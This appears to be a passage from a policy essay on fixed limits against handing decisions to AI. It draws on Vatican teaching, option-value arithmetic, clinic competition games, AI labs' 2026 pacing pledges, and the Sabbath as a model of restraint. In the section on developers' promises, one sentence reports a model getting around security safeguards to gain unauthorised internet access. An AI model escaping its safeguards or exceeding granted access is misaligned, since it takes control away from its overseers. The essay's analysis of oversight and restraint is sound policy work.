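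Leo also argues more broadly for slowness and public contest, and speaks of "disarming" competition, in paragraphs 106, 107, 110, 199 and 200. These passages bear more directly on gradual disempowerment than the ban in paragraph 198 does. The ban governs individual lethal decisions, whereas the worry about disempowerment is that handovers pile up faster than anyone can object, because everybody fears falling behind. On this view, people should want slowness, and not merely tolerate it as a result of being careful.

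Sixteen months earlier, the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) had set a different limit. Two Vatican departments issued this note on AI and human intelligence, and Pope Francis approved it. Like Leo, it rejects machines that choose to take a human life, but it also holds that decisions about treating patients must stay with people and "should never be delegated to AI". Read literally, that includes renewing a blood-pressure prescription. Leo's wording probably doesn't, unless the renewal counts as an irreversible decision because an outdated prescription could cause a stroke.

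The note supports AI that could bring good care to isolated people, which is similar to Doctronic's case for operating in counties that are short of doctors. It doesn't discuss patients whose only alternative to AI is going without a prescription renewal.

Most of the note's reasoning concerns responsibility. It argues that only a person can be a moral agent, so a human must bear ultimate responsibility for decisions people make with AI. But it also holds that people who follow an AI system's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated. If people stay responsible after delegating, a loss of responsibility can't be the whole reason that delegation is wrong. The note also gives a more practical reason, that when systems learn in ways nobody can follow, it becomes hard to work out who is responsible for a bad result.

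It also says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". If that were the only objection, the limit would depend on AI's performance and would lapse once AI could replicate moral discernment. A footnote rules out that reading by holding that even a future general AI that seemed truly intelligent would still be "functional in nature". For most uses of AI, though, the Vatican recommends evaluating each application in its own context, so it uses absolute prohibitions sparingly here even though it is comfortable with them.

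Leo doesn't define "irreversible". Death clearly qualifies. A court can overturn a deportation, but it can't give back the years spent abroad. Nearly every decision has some effect that nobody can undo, so a broad reading would forbid a navigation app from choosing a route, while a very narrow one would add little to the word "lethal". The word can also apply to the handover of a whole class of decisions. Each renewal in Utah might be easy to correct a month later, but handing over all renewals might not be easy to reverse once the doctors have gone.

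### The secular argument: keeping the option to go back

Economists have explained why an irreversible commitment deserves extra caution. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but development cannot be undone. Preservation therefore has extra value for a planner who expects to learn more. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD notes that it arises only where there is an opportunity to learn.

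Suppose a state is deciding whether to delegate some class of decisions to an AI system for ten years. The system is worth 10 units a year if it works as hoped. It has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case it loses 60 units a year. The state finds out after one year whether the system is harmful. To keep the arithmetic simple, a unit gained in year ten counts as much as a unit gained now.

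| Policy | If the system is sound (90%) | If it is harmful (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate now, irreversibly | 100 | −600 | 30 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Delegate now, reversibly | 100 | −60 | 84 |
| Ban permanently | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Irreversible delegation is worth 30 on average, and waiting is worth 51 more. By waiting, the state gives up one year's gain of 10 if the system is sound, which lowers the average payoff by 9, and avoids a loss of 600 if the system is harmful, which raises it by 60. These figures are plain averages, so the result doesn't assume that the state dislikes risk. With these payoffs, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 61, or about 1.6%.

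Reversible delegation is the best option, at 84, because the state collects the first year's gain and can still stop. Its advantage over waiting is small and exists only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 7. Above that, the first year of delegation loses more on average than it earns.

The permanent ban beats irreversible delegation only when the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 7. It never beats waiting, because a state that waits and learns of the danger can refuse just as firmly as one that banned the system at the start. The irreversibility argument therefore supports delaying delegation and keeping handovers reversible, but it gives no reason to refuse forever once the facts are known.

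These results all depend on how the state learns. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) explains that the original result applies when information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. With AI, delegating may be the only way to discover the harm. If so, a state that waits a year learns nothing and has nine years of the same gamble, worth 27 instead of 30, so waiting is slightly worse than going ahead.

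A pilot is the natural solution. If the state delegates 1% of the decisions in the first year and all of them afterwards if the system proves sound, the average is about 81, nearly the same as waiting with free information. This is the best argument for what Utah is doing. It holds for harms that appear in a small sample, such as a system often missing a dangerous drug interaction, but not for the harms in the gradual disempowerment argument. Doctors lose their skill, students avoid the specialty and clinics stop employing people who could take the work back, but this happens only after AI has taken over most of the work, so a pilot with 1,250 patients can't reveal it.

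A cautious state could let others delegate first and learn from them, which is a fair substitute for information that arrives by itself, as long as not everyone waits. If nobody will go first and a pilot can't show the harm, the state faces the bad choice in the table, between irreversible delegation and a ban. Which is better then depends on whether the chance of harm is above or below 1 in 7, or whatever the threshold is with realistic payoffs, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance.

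Keeping delegation reversible is also harder than writing reversibility into a contract. The figure of 84 assumes that the state discovers the harm at the end of the first year and restores human decision-makers at once. Each additional year reduces it by 6. If the state needs four more years to rebuild a workforce, reversible delegation is worth 60, well below the 81 from waiting. To keep the option of reversing, the state therefore has to accept the extra errors that come from keeping some doctors in practice.

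The arguments from commitment and irreversibility conflict over how hard a limit should be to repeal. Kydland and Prescott want a government to give up options because people respond badly when they expect it to use them, whereas Arrow and Fisher want a planner to keep options open because the planner will know more later. A limit that is hard to repeal gives the medical student a believable promise, but it also constrains a state that has just learned that the system is safe. The state can reconcile the two arguments by committing firmly to a minimum of human capacity, such as a certain number of practising doctors, and staying flexible about how much AI does beyond that.

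### Where fixed limits go wrong

People give up more under a fixed limit as machines improve. In the hypothetical state, the extra errors can't exceed 10,000 a year, because even a perfect system can only remove the errors doctors make. The other losses have no such maximum. A system may answer in seconds when a doctor takes a week, charge a few cents, or do something no doctor can do.

A larger gap also makes a ban harder to justify by the risk of harm. In the ten-year example, a ban beats irreversible delegation when the chance of harm is above 1 in 7. If the yearly gain doubles to 20, that threshold rises to 1 in 4, and at 60 it is 1 in 2. Someone who supported the limit because of the risk would eventually have to stop supporting it, even if their estimate of the risk stayed the same. Leo's argument doesn't have this problem, but people who don't share his premise have no reason to accept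 his conclusion.

The costs of the limit are also easier to see than its benefits. A patient who suffers because a doctor missed something the system would have caught can be identified and may sue, but nobody can identify the person who benefited because the state still had a few hundred practicing doctors. Pressure to relax the limit therefore grows even without competition, and it grows much faster when rivals have already dropped the limit.

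People can also dispute what a fixed limit covers. Under a rule that a doctor must decide, it is unclear whether a doctor complies by approving 200 recommendations in an hour, or by seeing only the 20 of 500 patients that software chose. In both cases the doctor has formal authority over the outcome, but the system has much of the real authority. The easiest way to check compliance is to look at who signed, but a workaround will keep the human signature. The *Antiqua et nova* test has this weakness, because the note still holds a doctor who follows every recommendation responsible, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the doctor or the system made the treatment decision.

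People can disagree about whether an act is a decision at all. Utah's agreement lets the system renew a prescription but not change a treatment plan, as though continuing a drug were a clerical matter. The medical board thinks every refill needs a new clinical assessment, which makes continuing a drug as much of a decision as stopping it. A statute that banned AI from "treatment decisions" would leave this disagreement to the courts.

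Rules written in advance can also draw the line in the wrong place. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes tried to replace a vague duty of care at railway crossings with a firm rule that a driver who couldn't otherwise be sure no train was coming had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, because a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to the car. The Supreme Court limited the rule and left more to the jury. Holmes had pictured the situation too simply, and people writing rules for AI have many more opportunities to make the same mistake.

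Personal rules can fail in a similar way. *Willpower and personal rules* treats miserliness, workaholism and anorexia as cases where people keep a rule long after it has stopped serving them, because relaxing it would feel like a collapse of self-control. It also finds that people achieve less self-control when outside constraints have controlled their behavior for them. If that carries over to institutions, a hospital that has kept doctors in charge only because the law required it may have no habit of restraint when the law changes.

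The most common mistake in using fixed limits to prevent gradual disempowerment is probably to put them on the most dramatic decisions. Fixed limits are easiest to defend for lethal force and other irreversible acts, but a society could observe all of those limits while handing over renewals, code review, hiring and the drafting of laws. Each of these decisions is reversible on its own, so a limit applied to one decision at a time is never triggered. To prevent the handover, a limit would have to protect something countable across many decisions, such as the number of people who still do the work, and such a number is a much less obvious point to agree on than "none".

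## What competition does to each kind of rule

If a state agreed on a fixed limit, such as the share of prescription renewals that doctors must still decide, clinics would have to keep to it while competing for patients, and the state would have to keep it in place while competing with other states. Whether the limit survives depends on how much a clinic gains by dropping it and on what each clinic expects the others to do.

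### Two games that are easy to confuse

Two hypothetical clinic chains operate in a state with no law on using AI to renew prescriptions. Each can keep a fixed limit, so that doctors decide every renewal, or delegate renewals to an AI system. In this example, which uses invented figures, each chain earns $10 million a year if both keep the limit. If only one delegates, it can cut its prices and take patients from its rival, so it earns $12 million and the rival earns $6 million. If both delegate, each earns $8 million, because neither gains patients, the price cuts use up the savings, and both later struggle to hire doctors for cases the system can't handle.

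| One chain's profit ($ million) | Rival keeps the limit | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the limit | 10 | 6 |
| Delegates, prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 8 |
| Delegates, assurance game | 9 | 8 |

With the figures in the middle row, the chains face a prisoner's dilemma. Each chain earns $2 million more by delegating, whatever its rival does, so both delegate and earn $8 million each, though they would earn $10 million each if both kept the limit. Neither can rely on the other's promise to keep it, because each earns more by breaking the promise.

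The bottom row changes one figure. Suppose patients distrust a clinic if it is the only one with no doctor on renewals, and its insurer charges it more, so that delegating alone earns only 9. Each chain then does better by doing whatever its rival does, so it is stable for both to keep the limit or for both to delegate. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A chain does better by keeping the limit if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will.

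Mutual assurance can therefore be enough in the second game, but it has to be credible. A chain that secretly plans to delegate earns 9 if its rival keeps the limit and 8 if its rival delegates, so it would also promise restraint. Inspections make such a promise more credible, and so does an action that would be expensive for a chain that planned to delegate.

The prisoner's dilemma needs collective enforcement, which applies the limit to every competitor at once. A $3 million penalty for delegating reduces a chain's profit from delegating alone from $12 million to $9 million, and its profit when both chains delegate from $8 million to $5 million. Keeping the limit is then the better choice whatever the other chain does. The chains should want this law, because it raises their profits from $8 million to $10 million each. A company that asks the government to restrict its whole industry may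 be trying to get out of a prisoner's dilemma, although it may also be trying to keep out new rivals.

These figures apply to a single choice. Chains that compete every year can retaliate, which sometimes makes restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, if each can see what the other is doing.

### What formal models add

I assumed that my clinics lose money when both delegate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives a similar loss from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker then has less to spend, which lowers sales at every firm.

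If a task costs $100 in wages and AI can do it for $70, a firm saves $30 by automating it. In one of their illustrative cases, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income and spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales for each automated task. With seven firms, the firm that automates bears only $5 of that loss, so all seven automate. Each then loses $35 in sales for every $30 it saves, which leaves it $5 worse off per task than if none had automated. This is the simplest version of the model, in which every task is equally easy to automate.

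If AI does the task for $30, each firm saves $70 and loses only $35 when they all automate. The owners now come out ahead, so they have no common interest in a ban, although their workers lose. A bargain among firms can protect human work only if the firms would be worse off when they all automate.

The owners might still want a limit on automation. In the fuller version of the model, each additional task is harder to automate than the last. With AI at $30 and the paper's other illustrative values, I calculate that the seven firms would together do best by automating 35% of tasks, but competition drives them to 65%. At 65%, the owners keep only about a quarter of the gain they would have made at 35%. A complete ban on automation would leave them worse off than competition does.

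Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that voluntary agreements can't solve this, because automating remains each firm's best choice whatever the others say. Neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits changes the incentive to automate. Only a tax on each automated task fully corrects it, and in the seven-firm example that tax would be $30. The result depends on displaced workers earning less afterwards. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too slowly, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think past experience makes this unlikely. The tax covers only lost sales. To cover lost human influence as well, a government would need to put a price on it, which nobody knows how to do.

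In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which firms can sustain restraint without a regulator. Two firms each choose how fast to improve their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate that the firms can't change. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

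If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and pacing (slowing to the speed of safety research) are both stable, as in the assurance game. If it is high, only pacing is stable, and a firm in the lead will stop and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up. Firms in this model may therefore restrain themselves out of self-interest, contrary to the common claim that competition prevents anyone from slowing down.

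The risk needed to motivate firms to pace can still be alarmingly high. Suppose racing together makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and safety research advances at half of full speed. Pacing would then cut profit growth to 10% a year. Under the model's formula, the firms are better off pacing together only if racing carries at least about a 10% risk of disaster a year, assuming the risk is the same however far they get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, so the calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. They note that firms that cared about wider losses would find it easier to pace.

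Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. This is a reason to inspect what companies use internally as well as what they sell.

Some races offer no immediate reward for mutual restraint. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Each earns 2.0 points if both choose unsafe and 1.0 if both choose safe. Unsafe choices do harm only later, through a risk that each company builds up for itself. Two players who cared only about the next round would have no reason to agree to choose safe development. Gradual disempowerment may be harder still to prevent, because its harms arrive later and fall on everybody.

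### How quickly a voluntary limit disappears

Even if nobody changes their mind, a limit can vanish because the organisations that keep it grow more slowly. Suppose organisations that keep the limit hold 90% of a market and those that delegate hold 10%, a ratio of 9 to 1. If *s* is the yearly growth advantage of delegating, the natural logarithm of that ratio (the log-odds) falls by *s* a year, so the two groups are equal after ln(9)/*s* years.

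With *s* at 0.05, the delegators gain about 5% a year on those who keep the limit, whose share takes 44 years to fall to half the market. With *s* at 0.5, the delegators gain about 65% a year and the fall takes 4.4 years. The advantage would probably grow as machines improve, so in the last column below, *s* starts at 0.05 and doubles every three years.

| Share of the market keeping the limit | *s* = 0.05 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* starts at 0.05 and doubles every three years |
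|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| After 5 years | 88% | 42% | 85% |
| After 10 years | 85% | 6% | 56% |
| After 15 years | 81% | under 1% | 1% |

In the last column, the limit still covers 85% of the market after five years, but almost none of it ten years later. So if the performance gap is still widening, a good early record is weak evidence that a voluntary limit will last.

The model is crude. Managers who copied a successful rival would speed up the decline, and loyal customers would slow it. If a fifth of patients insisted on a doctor whatever the price, the limit would survive for that fifth. This could matter a good deal, because some people would stay practised at making the decisions. But it would preserve human decisions as something particular customers buy, which is different from people having influence over the system as a whole.

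The people who care most about human control may also lose influence. If clinics that keep a limit on delegation shrink, they have less money for lobbying and fewer seats on the committees that write the next standards. This is the best reason for a supporter of a limit to hesitate before adopting it alone.

### When a penalty is large enough

A law can remove the growth advantage only if organisations obey it. An organisation that cares only about money will obey as long as the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is greater than what it gains by breaking the law.

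Suppose an inspector has a 10% chance each year of catching a clinic that illegally lets software make decisions, and the fine is $1 million. The expected penalty is $100,000 a year. If cheating is worth $20,000 in the first year and its value doubles annually, the clinic obeys for three years. In the fourth, cheating is worth $160,000 and the clinic stops obeying, although the fine and the chance of being caught are the same.

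A fine that rises with the clinic's gain avoids this. If the chance of detection is 10%, a fine of more than ten times the gain would deter the clinic however large the performance gap became. But a clinic can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of losing its licence may work better, since the licence becomes more valuable as the business does.

Violations may also become harder to detect as clinics find workarounds that keep a doctor's signature. If the chance of detection falls from 10% to 1%, the fine has to be ten times larger to have the same effect. An inspector could do better by measuring something hard to fake, such as how long doctors spend on each renewal or how often they overrule the software.

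### What happens after the threshold is met

A rule that allows delegation once AI performs better also needs enforcement, but mainly before the AI reaches that point. Until then, a clinic may want to delegate to a system that is slightly worse than its doctors but cheaper. Patients and their lawyers have some reason to help stop this, because the system makes more mistakes.

Once an AI system passes the performance test, a rule that allows delegation when AI performs better no longer limits it, and the speed of the handover depends on how much money delegating saves. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models the extreme case. As competition between people and AI for a task becomes sharper, the outcome approaches a simple comparison of their risk-adjusted costs. At that extreme, a doctor whose cost is only slightly higher loses the whole task.

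Competition also pushes states to lower the threshold itself. A company with a mediocre system will look for the state with the easiest test, and a state that wants the company's investment has a reason to make its test easier. Clinics in that state then gain an advantage, and clinics elsewhere ask their own regulators for an easier test too. Fixed limits face the same pressure, but people would more easily notice if a state relaxed one.

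Returning a task to people would be the hardest step. A clinic that noticed its AI system getting worse would have to rehire doctors while its rivals kept their savings. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) analyses a model with two basins separated by a saddle point, so the outcome depends on which side of a boundary the model starts from. The paper also includes a theorem about short-term gains followed by long-term losses. If real organisations behave like the model, a small delay in reversing a handover could matter far more than the same delay in starting one.

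A performance-contingent rule holds up under competition much better than a fixed limit does, because following it is only a small competitive disadvantage once an AI system has passed the performance test. But a market can end up with the same small number of human decision-makers under either this rule or a voluntary fixed limit, more slowly under the voluntary limit. Only a fixed limit that binds every serious competitor keeps people making the decisions.

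### Are fixed limits only stopgaps?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such limits can last. The measures they discuss include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue that pay for human participation. They point out that people have an incentive to evade expensive limits. They also argue that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI and others don't, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. They conclude that limits will "likely serve mostly as stopgaps", although possibly important ones.

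The calculations on evasion and selection support the case against a fixed limit when the limit is expensive, broad and local. They support it much less when any of those conditions is missing.

Clinics have little reason to evade a limit that costs them little. Suppose delegating every renewal gave clinics a yearly advantage of 0.5, and the advantage were proportional to the share of renewals delegated. Under the proposal that doctors alone decide a random 5% of renewals, breaking the limit would then be worth only 0.025 a year. The market share of clinics that keep the limit would take 88 years to fall from 90% to half, compared with 4.4 years if the limit barred all delegation. A state could reduce the pressure further by paying clinics for the extra expense, which Kulveit and colleagues' tax on AI revenue could fund. But the 5% limit stays cheap only while the performance gap stays moderate.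 If the full advantage rose to 5, breaking the 5% limit would be worth as much as breaking a 50% limit is when the full advantage is 0.5.

A narrow limit can last if it covers decisions where organisations don't compete much. A town doesn't lose business to another because its juries are slower, and a country doesn't fall behind in trade because people count its votes. But some narrow limits are still hard to keep. A ban on machines deciding to kill covers few decisions, yet an army may believe that its survival depends on making those decisions quickly. Narrow limits also leave more ordinary decisions open to delegation.

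When competing organisations share a limit, none of them falls behind the others by keeping it. Laws that closed every shop on Sunday worked this way. How many competitors have to share the limit depends on the industry. A clinic in Utah competes mostly with others that treat Utah patients, so a state law can cover nearly all of them, while a software company competes with firms in dozens of countries. AI is a worldwide technology, but not every decision people might delegate to it is subject to worldwide competition.

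Each of these exceptions might be safe from foreign competition on its own, but many of them together might not be. A country that kept people in thousands of local decisions would divert money and talent from its export industries and armed forces. Sahoo accepts this kind of waste and proposes constitutionally protected budgets and a requirement that humans make certain decisions. But the proposal doesn't explain how a country that accepts the waste would keep up with one that doesn't.

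Hendrycks and colleagues are even more pessimistic about agreements between rival states. They argue that armed forces want exactly the capabilities that an AI moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing development in secret. They prefer deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Their objection is strongest for military technology. A government can check much more easily whether a rival still requires human judges than whether it is training a secret model.

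### What AI developers did with their own promises

AI developers have tested voluntary restraint in practice. Their promises mostly concern how fast to build AI, a different question from whether doctors should decide renewals. But the two questions are similar when companies use AI to do AI research, because a company that delays doing so keeps people in charge of work that a machine might do faster.

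In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a policy that dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge bound only Anthropic, so a pause would have given rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. The prisoner's dilemma predicts that promises of this kind will fail, though one company's reversal doesn't show that competition always defeats them. Customers can also apply pressure, as the US military did in its dispute with Anthropic.

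Later in 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary, but did not ask for a pause. Some signatories had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

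In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on reducing its risks can keep up. He wrote that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make the risks worse. He also defended staying in the race, arguing that refusing to build AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* recounts that Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could substantially reduce the risk.

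Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access similar to an employee's.

If the companies are in an assurance game, these statements should help, but a company that intended to keep racing would also have had good reason to make them. The promise to admit evaluators is more informative, because evaluators could catch a company hiding its progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this sort of transparency makes pacing easier to sustain.

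Some companies have since delayed training, to their own disadvantage. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

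Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes the delay a more convincing signal than the September endorsements, but still a limited one. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time. The company also benefits directly from better protection against theft of its models, so it might have chosen some delay even if it expected nobody to follow.

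Google apparently didn't follow. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had praised Amodei's September essay, but according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis may still have been sincere, because releasing a model is different from training a more powerful one, and he had proposed an industry-wide body that could coordinate a slowdown, not a slowdown by Google alone. Until other companies slow down, a company that would slow down only if everyone did would act the same as one that never meant to.

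### Turning a promise into a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asks for legislation. His reason, as summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, is that a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public. He describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

One of those measures is a short fixed limit on delegation. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable, although it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants the law to impose a limit of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer and let a government agency extend it. The limit applies however good the model is, and is meant to give people time to study a system before it helps build its successor.

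The difference between the two periods fits the reasoning behind collective enforcement. Where rivals are only a few months apart, a company that waited 60 to 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. If every company waited, none would lose ground to the others. A waiting period is also easier to understand than a safety score, although an inspector would need access to a company's internal systems to check that it had waited.

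Amodei's other main proposal is closer to a performance-contingent rule. It would let regulators block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and gives no figures. Companies would therefore have the same reasons to argue over the measure and the pass mark as in prescription renewals, but with far more money at stake.

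Critics disagree with Amodei for opposite reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would control AI. He also argued that rules written around large labs would let those labs shape the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this. But a small company that caught up with the leaders would come under rules its established rivals had helped write, so a limit that solves the prisoner's dilemma can also protect incumbents.

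In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic is doing too little. Amodei hopes that a successful company with good safety practices will push others to copy them. Thezvi replies that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic also encourages others to race, and that its own safety standards are still badly inadequate. A company could also set an example from second place. The reply challenges the usual excuse for staying competitive, because rivals are partly responding to the company's presence in the race.

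A law in one country would leave foreign competition in place. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and to limit Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. By slowing China too, these measures would reduce how much of its lead the US lost by slowing down, though they could also make China less willing to cooperate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, even though the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. Whether starting with domestic regulation works depends on how long the US lead lasts. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up a noticeable part of it each time it delayed a new generation of models.

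## The Sabbath as a model of deliberate restraint

Anthropic's 14-day wait limits when people may use a machine, however good the machine is. The Jewish Sabbath is a much older rule that limits when people may work. Jewish communities have kept it for more than two thousand years, sometimes while facing enemies who knew which day they would stop. They have also had to decide whether machines may run on the Sabbath, because a mill can keep running while its owner rests.

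### How Jewish law builds the limit

The Sabbath lasts from just before sundown on Friday until nightfall on Saturday. The calendar sets the time, so nobody has to judge each week whether resting is worthwhile.

The Bible forbids work on the Sabbath but gives no full list of what counts as work. The Mishnah, a code of Jewish law that rabbis compiled around 200 CE, lists 39 categories ("forty-less-one") in Shabbat 7:2, including ploughing, baking, weaving two threads, writing two letters, lighting a fire and carrying an object from one domain to another, such as from a house into the street. The Jewish Theological Seminary's *Mishnah Shabbat 7:2* sorts them into four groups, beginning with the steps for making bread. The traditional commentary in *Mishnayos Shabbos Perek 7 Mishnah 2* links them to the building of the Tabernacle, the portable sanctuary in Exodus. Writing is on the list, for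 example, because the builders marked matching boards with letters.

The exact thresholds had a practical use while the Temple stood, because anyone who broke the Sabbath by accident owed a separate sin offering for each category of work. COJS's *Mishnah Shabbat 7:1-2* explains that the rabbis defined the categories for this reason. The article *39 Melachot of Shabbat* suggests that a later editor inserted the list, and that the phrase "forty minus one" made it easier to remember. New activities fall under the existing categories by analogy, so typing, for instance, counts as a form of writing.

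The rabbis added precautionary rules, known as *shvut*, around these categories. For example, a Jew generally may not ask a non-Jew to do forbidden work, although non-Jews have no duty to rest. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) explains that only the need to save a life overrides the 39 categories, while illness, human dignity or the performance of a commandment can override many of the precautionary rules. People under pressure can therefore relax some of the precautionary rules without breaking the core prohibitions.

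A hospital could copy this structure. Its core rule might be that a doctor decides every renewal, and its outer rule might be that the doctor writes down an opinion before seeing the software's. When short of staff, the hospital could suspend the outer rule and keep the core one.

The Sabbath commandment in Exodus 20 also applies to the whole community, including servants, animals and resident foreigners, so a family can't rest while its servants keep the business going. The community could enforce the rule on its merchants, but not on foreign armies.

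### The exception for saving life

The Talmud, a collection of rabbinic debate, gives several reasons for breaking the Sabbath to save a life. In Yoma 85b, translated in Sefaria's *343: Saving a Life*, Rabbi Shimon ben Menasya reads the Torah as teaching, "Desecrate one Shabbat on his behalf so he will observe many Shabbatot." Rabbi Yonatan ben Yosef argues that God put the Sabbath in people's hands and did not require them to die for it. Shmuel infers from Leviticus, which tells people to live by the commandments, that they shouldn't die by them.

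Rava, a later rabbi, thought that only Shmuel's argument withstood every objection. One objection to a rival argument was that it covered only lives in certain danger, and rescuers are rarely certain. The Mishnah's example, in Sefaria's *The Imperative to Save Life*, is a rockslide that may have buried someone. Rescuers dig even if they don't know whether anyone is there, or whether the person is alive or Jewish. If they find a body, they stop digging, because the reason for the exception no longer applies.

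Rabbi Shimon argues that breaking the Sabbath to save a life allows more observance later. That can't be the whole reason for the exception, because the legal guide *For Whom Do We Desecrate Shabbat?* requires rescuing a person who will never keep the Sabbath, even if the rescue only prolongs a dying person's life for a short while. The exception protects life for its own sake, so it doesn't depend on whether saving the person is best for the rule.

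Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist, insisted that people break the Sabbath openly to save a life. In a passage that Sefaria quotes, he wrote that adult scholars should do the work themselves instead of leaving it to "heathens, minors, slaves or women", and that nobody should delay it. His ranking of people reflects his time, but the instruction is sensible, because when a community's most learned members break a rule for a reason everybody knows, their neighbours have little cause to see it as a lapse. The whole community learns the excuse in advance, unlike Bénabou and Tirole's dieter, who loses confidence because he forgets his.

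The exception depends on danger, so the Sabbath remains a fixed limit however profitable Saturday trading would be.

In medicine, however, danger and performance are hard to separate. In the hypothetical state described earlier, requiring doctors to decide every renewal caused 6,000 extra errors a year, some of which might be fatal. If even a possible danger to life overrode the limit, almost every renewal could fall under the exception. One reasonable reply is that a rockslide is an emergency in a particular place, while a better error rate slightly lowers the risk across a population. That distinction would not console the family of a patient whom the software would have saved. A Sabbath-style limit therefore fits most easily where mistakes are rarely fatal.

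### Enemies who knew the rule

Enemies took advantage of the Sabbath long before anyone wrote the Mishnah. Josephus, in *The Antiquities of the Jews*, a history from around 94 CE, describes how Ptolemy, one of Alexander the Great's successors, entered Jerusalem on a Sabbath by pretending he had come to offer sacrifices. The people were resting and didn't suspect him, so he took the city easily. Agatharchides, a Greek writer of the second century BCE whose account appears in *Judeans: Agatharchides of Knidos on the Sabbath*, blamed the inhabitants for persisting in their "folly" instead of protecting the city.

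The most severe test came around 167 BCE, when the Seleucid king Antiochus IV was trying to suppress Jewish practice. The USCCB's *1 Maccabees* (2:29-41) describes how many Jews fled to the wilderness with their families and animals. The king's soldiers followed them and prepared to attack on the Sabbath, but offered to spare anyone who came out and obeyed the king. The refugees refused, and they did not throw stones or block the entrances to their hiding places. About a thousand people died. In Josephus's version, the soldiers burned them in caves.

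Mattathias, who led the revolt, mourned them with his followers. They reasoned that if everyone did the same, the enemy would soon destroy them all, and they decided, "Let us fight against anyone who attacks us on the sabbath."

Their reasoning is the same as in the market-share calculation, except that the group keeping the strictest limit disappears in an afternoon rather than over several decades. If everyone who kept the strict rule died, nobody would be left to keep any version of it. The change was narrow, allowing people to fight on the Sabbath only against those who attacked them. Nobody could doubt the commitment of the people who made it, because Mattathias had just killed a man for offering a pagan sacrifice. A software company that asks for a waiver lacks that credibility, even when its reasons are good.

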